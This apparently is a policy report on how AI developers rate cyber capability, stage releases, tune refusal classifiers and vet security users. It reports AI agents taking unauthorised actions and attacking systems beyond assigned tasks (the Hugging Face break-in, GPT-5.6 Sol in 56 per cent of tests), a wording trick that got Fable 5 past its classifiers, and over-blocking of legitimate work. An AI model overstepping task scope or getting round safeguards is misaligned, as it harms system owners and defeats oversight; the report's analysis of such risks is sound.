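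None of these published cases combines a malicious user with one of the strongest models running without safeguards. The spies and criminals in Anthropic's reports used models below the Mythos class, and no one was directing the agents that broke into Hugging Face towards a more damaging goal.

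## When does a developer judge a model too capable for open release?

How developers release the strongest models largely determines whether criminals can use them without safeguards. Each developer decides for itself when a model is too dangerous for the public. OpenAI has set written thresholds for cyber ability, while Anthropic seems to have decided case by case. Both soon released models with this level of ability to the public, but blocked the most dangerous functions and gave selected organisations fuller access.

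### OpenAI's two thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". Both are meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Level | A model reaches it if it can | What OpenAI then requires |
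|---|---|---|
| High | Clear away obstacles that now limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out, for example by automatically running a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real attacks | Security controls to protect the model; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale use inside OpenAI; contributions to better cyberdefence policies and tools |
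| Critical | Use tools, with no person involved, to find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard; safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release |

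A hardened target has strong defences. The High level covers models that would make familiar attacks easier and more common, and the Critical level covers those that could create a new kind of threat.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might get past the refusals. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, because better tools may later enable the same model to do more. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

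The definitions leave a lot to judgement, such as how many systems count as "many". In a later post, OpenAI described a High model as one that can write working zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting with an intrusion takes less ability than automating one, so a model's rating could depend on which wording OpenAI applied.

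The requirements for safeguards are even vaguer. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for how often they may fail. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

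### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February and now publishes Risk Reports on all its deployed models, along with a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic (2026) summarises each revision up to version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. The summaries mention thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but none for cyber. Anthropic's announcements about Mythos Preview and Fable 5 do not refer to a threshold in the policy either. Anthropic therefore seems to have made its main cyber release decisions outside its formal scale.

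The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets a formal cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe expected harm. Before Google makes such a model generally available, an internal body must accept the company's written case that its safeguards are adequate.

These policies do not give outsiders a common scale for comparing models. If Anthropic's claims about the zero-days that Mythos Preview found and exploited are accurate, the model might have met OpenAI's definition of Critical in April 2026, almost five months before OpenAI first gave one of its own models that rating.

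### Mythos Preview: partners only

On 7 April Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to the 11 outside launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

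Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted the public to be able to use models of this class eventually. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards on a less capable model. Its objection to open release was therefore that the model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle at the time.

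Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had strict classifiers, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

### Fable 5: released, suspended and released again

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both versions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

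The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This suggests the bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift (help beyond what other available tools already provide).

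Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, and its post omits the government's reasoning. However, comparing the results with those of weaker models is a sensible test, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the suspension looks hard to justify in hindsight. But officials had to act before anyone had done these tests, and they had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

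The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Mythos 5 became available again to a set of US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June.

### Astra: rated Critical and released

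OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August, when it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI gave the model a definite Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) but judged its safeguards good enough for release.

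OpenAI based the rating on benchmark results and on tests led by security experts. In those tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user administrator privileges. OpenAI named neither product. Two products may not amount to the "many" systems in the definition, so the company seems to have interpreted its threshold cautiously.

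OpenAI was less strict about the halt that the framework requires. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, followed by smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical rating, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It may have believed its new controls met the framework's Critical standard, but its September post doesn't specify how reliable the controls must be. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still promising a revision in mid-August, but in September it rated Astra by the existing definition.

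OpenAI now monitors every internal use of Astra that involves tools, and estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing those uses require.

OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public with its advanced cyber functions restricted. A small group of testers would get those functions first, and other defenders would follow through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested ways to get around the safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra carried out the rest, which classifiers and monitoring would have to catch. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a determined attacker with a new method might do better.

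Because of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around one known incident. AISI's September tests of Astra involved attacks on targets outside the permitted scope, which is a reason not to assume that the result holds more generally.

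OpenAI has also delayed a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) cites it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

### The argument for staged release

Staged release means giving a model first to people who will use it to repair software, and to others later or with more restrictions. The case for it rests on four premises:

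- The ability helps both attackers and defenders.
- Attackers would gain more from it at first.
- Defenders with early access will fix important flaws.
- Rivals will match the model within months.

If all four are true, an immediate open release would help attackers most, and keeping the model from everyone would waste the months before rivals catch up. The best choice would then be to give defenders access first.

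The ability to find and exploit flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but not always equally. Anthropic argues that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more. A critic could reply that withholding a model that is very good at finding flaws therefore does more harm than good. Anthropic responds by restricting only part of the work, blocking Fable 5 from writing exploits and from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. This response is convincing for exploits but weaker for finding flaws, because defenders most need a better model to find the flaws that other models miss.

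**Attackers would gain more at first.** An attacker can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write and test a fix, and wait for every owner to install it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* appears to take the opposite view. It calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage. But OpenAI also wants defenders to fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available, so the advantage presumably depends on defenders getting the tools first.

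A better objection is that there is no direct evidence of whether attackers or defenders would gain more, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has openly released one of its strongest models without safeguards. Supporters of staged release can reply that too much caution is easier to correct than too little, since a developer can widen access later but cannot undo attacks that have already happened.

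The evidence so far is mixed on whether defenders with early access will fix important flaws. By 2 November Anthropic knew of fixes for only about 12 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had reported to maintainers. It may not have heard of every fix, and maintainers may have repaired the most important flaws first, but early access is of limited use if defenders cannot keep up with the vulnerabilities reported to them.

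Early access also favours large firms. The launch partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and they received a tool that competitors outside the programme could not buy. OpenAI argues in a cybersecurity plan that such abilities should not be confined to "a small number of selected organizations", because national resilience depends on many kinds of defenders. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and gains from this argument, and it first released Astra's own advanced functions to a small group of testers.

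The best reply is that a few organisations make the software that almost everyone uses. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, even the smallest firm is protected once it installs the update. Such updates do not fix mistakes in a firm's own network, such as the accounting firm's wrong setting and saved password.

**Rivals will match the model within months.** In May 2026 Anthropic expected this to take 6 to 12 months. By one measure it took weeks, since GPT-5.5 finished as many runs of AISI's simulated network attack as the first version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had safeguards of its own, so its release did not give every attacker what Glasswing's partners had. A critic could still conclude that so short a delay is not worth the trouble, but the more important date is when someone releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards, for example one with open weights.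 Whether defenders can do enough before then is a separate question.

A careless rival could also lead other developers to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions should prevent developers from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to one another, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

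Developers grade their own models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. OpenAI's published ratings have tended towards caution, though. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, and gave Astra a rating that delayed its release. But these cases don't show how often developers rate a model too low, since a developer would have no reason to announce a danger it had missed.

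Some critics think developers exaggerate the danger because it serves their interests. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the suspicion that developers call for a slowdown because they want to spend less on an expensive race. Alarm may also be good publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release suggests that it is very capable. Anthropic did sell access to Mythos Preview, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out.

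However, a company can profit from a true warning. AISI's tests and FreeBSD's security notices support part of what Anthropic claimed. The warnings also came with setbacks that a publicity campaign would normally avoid, such as the paused training at OpenAI. The profit motive is a good reason to discount claims nobody else can check, including most of the unpublished exploits, but not those that outsiders have confirmed.

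### Who can check or stop a release

Outside testers mostly depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's framework provides for independent tests of a model or its safeguards only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. For Astra, the company promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Government testers can measure such a model's abilities and try to get past its safeguards before a broad release. The promise does not include a right to delay the release if the testers find a problem. Anthropic has also authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

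Testers with access only to a finished model can check its abilities and try to break its safeguards, but they cannot easily check how the company uses more powerful versions internally. Embedded assessments would let outsiders look more deeply at risks that depend on a developer's internal systems and practices. GovAI, a research organisation, lists a September paper on these assessments alongside its *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*.

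Governments can do more than testers. The US government needed only three days to force Fable 5 off the market, but export controls are a crude tool for this because they apply to a user's nationality, which has little to do with whether a safeguard works. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more direct power to restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes cyber offence among the risks it covers, as an account of how its practices fit the EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI.

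Restricting public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because an unreleased research model carried out most of it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing. Four developers disclosed these actions between July and October, and about half affected an outside party.

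OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions under a board committee's oversight, so control remains inside the company. In October three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, published recommended practices for preventing and handling incidents during training and testing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would go further by having government agencies set hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires, and by placing independent examiners inside the companies, as at large banks and nuclear power plants.

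## How does a developer decide which security requests to refuse?

Anthropic and OpenAI mainly consider whether a request would help attackers more than defenders. They refuse requests for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and accept requests for help installing a security update. For the many requests between these extremes, a developer also has to decide how many legitimate requests it will block to stop one additional harmful request.

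### The layers a request passes through

Suppose the accounting firm's administrator uses an ordinary account to send Claude Fable 5 her request, "Prove that the flaw in this file server can be exploited". Several safeguards apply to the request, and they can lead to different outcomes.

A developer can set out in a written policy which security requests it doesn't allow. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to find or exploit flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation, but makes an exception for security research on systems that the user owns, operates or has permission to test. An administrator may therefore test the system they run, while a stranger needs permission. The policy gives Anthropic grounds to warn a user who breaks it, or to limit, suspend or close their account, but it doesn't stop the user from sending the request.

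The model itself may also refuse requests. Claude learns during training to refuse help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). This behaviour remains when a developer turns off the filters around a model, which is why GPT-5.4 refused some of the ExploitGym tasks. Wang and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 refused 23.

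Classifiers check both the request and the model's output. In 2025 Anthropic described its classifiers as Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations, with several running at once. They could stop a response or add instructions that steered the model towards a safer one. Fable 5's classifiers should block the administrator's request because she is asking for an exploit. She would see a notice, and the request would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Opus models have classifiers too, so she might not get the exploit from Opus 4.8 either.

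The classifier would thus block something the policy permits. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

Whether a developer refuses a request also depends on the account. Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some refusals for vetted users and can restrict accounts that look suspicious. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the restrictions for organisations that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. If suspicious activity exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access during a review. If an organisation gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may block only the user concerned, after human review and warnings; otherwise, everyone in the organisation may lose access because of one person.

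In early 2026 OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, but its current rules for these organisations still include account-level limits. It adds request-level blocks for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, possibly because that leaves it less to review afterwards.

Reviewing interactions afterwards can catch misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of a larger problem with the account. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign gave Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate, and this kind of review could connect them. But by then the attackers may already have used the results. OpenAI has made its safeguards for Astra better at taking earlier conversations into account.

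### Why the layers disagree

A classifier covers only certain harms, so a model may decline a request that the classifier allows. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, do not cover scams without malicious software. Anthropic uses other classifiers for some related topics, and Claude's training may also lead it to decline such requests.

Training also makes refusals more likely without guaranteeing them. GPT-5.4 refused only 4 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks, although every task asked for an exploit. A developer that wants to block a whole type of request therefore needs something more consistent than training.

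A developer can also set a classifier to block work that the model would otherwise do. In ExploitGym, the same GPT-5.5 model wrote 120 working exploits with OpenAI's filters off and none with them on.

A developer that leaves part of the decision to a classifier can update the classifier without retraining the main model, as Anthropic did within three weeks of the Amazon report on Fable 5. The developer can also turn off the classifier for vetted users and leave the main model's trained refusals in place.

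A model's refusals and a classifier protect best together when they make different mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests. If a classifier missed 5 per cent of such requests (a hypothetical figure) and its mistakes were unrelated to Astra's, about 0.4 per cent would get past both. If the same wording tended to fool both, the share could be as high as 5 per cent.

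OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its tests of this kind cover the model without the classifiers that customers face. The tests therefore don't measure how often the model and the classifiers fail together.

### Anthropic's four categories

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. The list has four categories.

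| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems; hiding from antivirus software | Block all of it | It helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal or could do very great harm |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; moving through a network in a security test; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it for now | Professionals do this work every day, but it imitates a real attack |
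| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution | People use it more for defence than for attack |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw; installing updates; searching logs for signs of an intruder | Allow it | It improves security and offers little or no chance of abuse |

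The administrator can therefore get Fable 5's help with installing the update and checking whether anyone has already broken in, but not with proving that the flaw is exploitable. If the stranger asked for help with each step of the attack, the classifiers should block the exploit, the privilege escalation and the move to the backup machine as high-risk dual use. Copying the stolen documents to the stranger's own computer would be a prohibited use.

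Anthropic wants the classifiers to block both prohibited and high-risk uses, so ordinary users would notice no difference between the two categories. But it expects to block high-risk uses only until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are acting in good faith. It has not said the same about prohibited uses, though it may add or remove individual items.

Anthropic's reason for the prohibited category resembles Linder and colleagues' proposal to weigh how much a request would help an attacker against how much it would help a defender. But Anthropic does not apply this test strictly. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including avoiding detection and moving data out of a network, but prohibits them anyway because they are common in real attacks and could do so much harm.

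A classifier may also struggle to tell the categories apart. In July, Anthropic listed analyzing malware to see how it works as benign and debugging malware as prohibited, though both tasks start with the same code and may involve many of the same questions. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* was warning ordinary users that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. Anthropic may have changed the categories, or the classifiers may often have confused the two tasks.

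The same guidance allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. But a classifier can't easily identify who owns a piece of code, and anyone can download open-source code.

### The rule for finding flaws

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Anthropic therefore wants to stop Fable 5 from finding a flaw only if other widely available models cannot find it. This rule depends on uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with Fable 5 that they could not do with those other models. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that another model can find gives little protection and denies defenders a chance to fix it.

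The line therefore moves whenever a rival releases a better model. Anthropic's draft scale for rating safeguard failures illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used piece of Java software. In the example, someone gets past a model's safeguards and has the model find this flaw. In December 2021, assuming that no other tool could find it, this would have been a serious failure. Today the same failure would get the lowest rating, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The rule for finding flaws also depends on what other tools can do.

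It is reasonable for a developer to stop blocking an ability that rivals have already made available to everyone. Anthropic's rule is less clear when rivals also have filters. Suppose two developers with equally capable models both follow it. If each counts what the other's model could do without filters, both will conclude that the ability is already widely available and stop blocking it. Attackers would then gain an ability that neither company had offered to the public. Counting only what the other's customers can get is safer because both developers would keep blocking, but each would have to test its rival's safeguards as well as its model.

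The developer also has to know which flaws other models can find. This is fairly easy to check for one known flaw, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. But a classifier has to judge a request before anyone knows which flaw the model will find. A request to check a file looks the same whether the file contains an obvious mistake or one that experts have missed for 27 years. The classifier can also check the model's answer before the user sees it, but it still has to estimate whether another model would have found the flaw.

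The answer also depends on how many attempts the other model gets. Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs. If a weaker model would find the same flaw once in ten thousand runs, an attacker with enough money could still find it with that model. A precise rule would have to specify a budget, and Anthropic's published rule does not.

Anthropic probably relies on rough signs of difficulty. It describes the flaws it wants to block as very complex and says that usually only top security experts can identify them. A classifier can probably recognise complexity more easily than it can compare two models. But several models may already be able to find some complex flaws, and blocking those would hinder defenders for no benefit.

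### How OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI draws a similar line for exploits. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of Astra can review code for security problems and write fixes, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be exploited. So neither company's newest public model would fulfill the administrator's request, although Anthropic would pass it to an older model.

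OpenAI bases its refusals on the harm it wants to prevent, while Anthropic bases its rule for finding flaws on what other models can do. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards must stop malicious users from writing exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems and from carrying out entire attacks on well-defended targets. These goals closely follow its definition of the Critical level. They stay the same when a competitor releases a better model, unless OpenAI uses the clause in its framework that allows weaker safeguards in response.

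Astra refuses much more than these goals require. It would refuse to write the exploit for the accounting firm's server, even though the flaw is public and the server is not a well-defended critical system. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users' work more at launch than the company ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security, or tasks in which an agent runs for a long time.

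OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from ordinary users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic's four categories set the same limits for all ordinary users of Fable 5. OpenAI's approach can spare most people some unnecessary refusals, but OpenAI has to identify the risky users correctly. This is difficult when an attacker uses a new account with no history or a stolen account with someone else's history.

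Both companies leave room to change which requests they refuse. Anthropic has asked for criticism of its categories and says they may change. OpenAI planned an advisory council to help it set the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse.

### The safety margin

No classifier sorts every request correctly, so a developer has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, because a few of them might not be. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

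An example with invented numbers shows a possible downside of a larger margin. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the developer can choose between two filter settings.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked (of 1,000) | 950 (95%) | 990 (99%) | 40 more |
| Legitimate requests blocked (of 999,000) | 49,950 (5%) | 149,850 (15%) | 99,900 more |
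| Malicious share of all blocked requests | 1.9% | 0.7% | |

Even at the looser setting, which catches 95 per cent of malicious requests, fewer than 2 in 100 blocked requests are malicious, because legitimate requests are so much more common. The stricter setting blocks about 2,500 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious request it stops.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a malicious request would do. Suppose each wrongly blocked request costs the user $10 in lost time. Stopping one more malicious request then costs about $25,000. Blocking many of these requests would prevent no damage, because the sender cannot use the answer or could get it elsewhere. If blocking a hundred malicious requests prevents only one attack, each prevented attack costs about $2.5 million. That would be worth spending to stop an attack that could shut down a power grid, but not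 to protect a small firm's documents.

How strict the setting should be also depends on the share of requests that are malicious. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious, the stricter setting would stop 400 more of them but block 99,000 more legitimate ones, or about 250 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one stopped. A strict setting is therefore easier to justify for a group of suspicious accounts, whose requests are more likely to be malicious, than for everyone. This supports OpenAI's decision to vary how strict the setting is.

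Wrongly blocking a request can leave a flaw unfixed as well as waste the defender's time. Suppose one in every 2,500 wrongful blocks led to a break-in that the defender would otherwise have prevented. The stricter setting would then cause about 40 break-ins. It would do as much harm as good even if each of the 40 additional malicious requests it stopped would have led to an equally serious break-in.

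Anthropic sends requests blocked on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so a user whose harmless question is blocked by mistake can still get an answer. This helps less if the user chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 could not do the work.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This average includes sessions unrelated to security, so it is not comparable with the 5 per cent in the example. If one session in ten concerned a sensitive topic (another invented figure) and the safeguards triggered only in those sessions, they could interrupt up to half of them.

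Changing the margin reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A better classifier could reduce both, but it takes time to develop. Anthropic says it tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release Fable 5 safely and quickly. The size of the margin therefore depends partly on the release schedule.

Anthropic has since tightened its limits on programming requests, following the Amazon report. In biology, where Fable 5 has a similar margin, a later update lets through many more harmless requests than at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

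### ExploitGym with the safeguards on

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's default filters on, and the filters blocked every attempt to write an exploit. In 88.2 per cent of cases, they stopped the agent before it had used any tools. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 successful requests to the model before the filters stopped it, but it was still surveying the target and had made no progress towards an exploit.

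This is strong evidence that the filters work when a user openly asks for an exploit. The researchers used their default instructions, which did not disguise the task and were essentially the same for every flaw. The test therefore repeated one type of request many times and provides little evidence about other types.

The test also did not measure false positives, so a filter that blocked every security request would have had the same perfect result. The requests came from researchers testing the model on isolated copies of software, so all the blocks were false positives in the ordinary sense.

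Anthropic obtained a similar result in an internal test, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic set Fable 5 to block requests instead of passing them to the older model, and did not try to evade the classifiers. The model made no progress on offensive tasks, which ranged from surveying a target to moving through a network.

An outside partner also tried 30 publicly known techniques for getting past safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful requests. But each request was a single message, and a real attack usually takes a long exchange in which many steps look harmless. People can sometimes get around filters, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

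## Who may use a model with fewer refusals, and on what terms?

Security professionals whose work the classifiers block can apply for an account on which a model refuses less. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes and ask applicants who they are, what work they do and how they protect their accounts. OpenAI relaxes refusals on its newest models only for the most closely vetted organisations. Anthropic gives everyone it approves access to the same models but varies the work each may do.

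### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

In December 2025 OpenAI planned a system to let only known groups use its latest models for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. The programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added a version of its general model that refused fewer security requests from verified defenders. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* reports that this version could also reverse engineer programs.

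By May the programme had three levels. The first two were the ordinary and vetted accounts whose responses to a request for an exploit OpenAI had compared. The third gave access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*, this model also attacked a test server and took it over. OpenAI said the model was less restrictive than GPT-5.5 but no more capable.

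On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. It adds models that OpenAI trained for this work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber and, since November, GPT-6 Cyber, which requires separate approval.

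Under OpenAI's current terms, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models. On GPT-6 Astra, a Blue user gets the same refusals as the public unless their organisation also has approval for Red. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red reduces refusals. In December, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI requires an additional security review before it gives anyone wider access.

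### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three. Defense Access is for people who protect systems, including individual researchers and open-source maintainers. Red Team Access is for organisations that imitate attackers, in their own networks or as a business. Specialized Access is for the few organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks.

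All three tiers include Mythos models. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. Six months later, an individual with a paid plan and a government photo ID could apply for a newer Mythos model, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days. The individual would still face more restrictions than a red team, because Anthropic sets safeguards by tier.

The accounting firm's administrator would probably apply for Defense Access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access, however. Her request for proof that the flaw can be exploited falls between the two, since the usual proof is an exploit. Approval would therefore not guarantee her an answer. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may block permitted work at every tier.

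### The terms compared

Many organisations use the models through an API, which lets their own software send requests. An API key is a secret code that identifies the sender, so anyone who steals the key can send requests in the organisation's name. The account rules in the table are meant to make such theft harder.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Blue: adults, organisations and governments. Red: organisations only, though a few individuals have access as exceptions | Defense: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized: organisations only |
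| Permitted work | Blue: malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and updates. Red: advanced security tests and vulnerability research | Defense: much the same as Blue. Red Team: penetration tests and exploit development. Specialized: attacks on critical infrastructure with its owner's permission |
| Identity checks | Individuals: identity verification. Organisations: business verification and a review of their suitability | Individuals: photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations: business verification, plus evidence of their security work for the higher tiers |
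| Account security | Individuals: a physical security key. Red: a single company login. GPT-6 Cyber: API requests only from approved network addresses, by default | Defense: a second login step and API keys that change at least weekly. Higher tiers: company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing connections, background checks and logins that resist fake websites |
| User limits | No published number; administrators choose the users | Defense: none by default. Red Team: 75. Specialized: 25 |
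| Data retention | Approval does not include an exemption from retention; customers have to arrange one separately | Required, unless the organisation already has an exemption |
| Still forbidden | Work with malicious intent or beyond what the system's owner has authorised; giving customers access | Mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that make services unavailable, physical damage, extortion, election interference, requests with a stated malicious intent; serving customers without a separate approval |
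| Government's role | Governments can apply as users | The US government helps review every Specialized application; government red teams can apply as users |

From 15 December 2026, Anthropic also requires phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access users and no longer accepts long-lived API keys from them. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI has tightened restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

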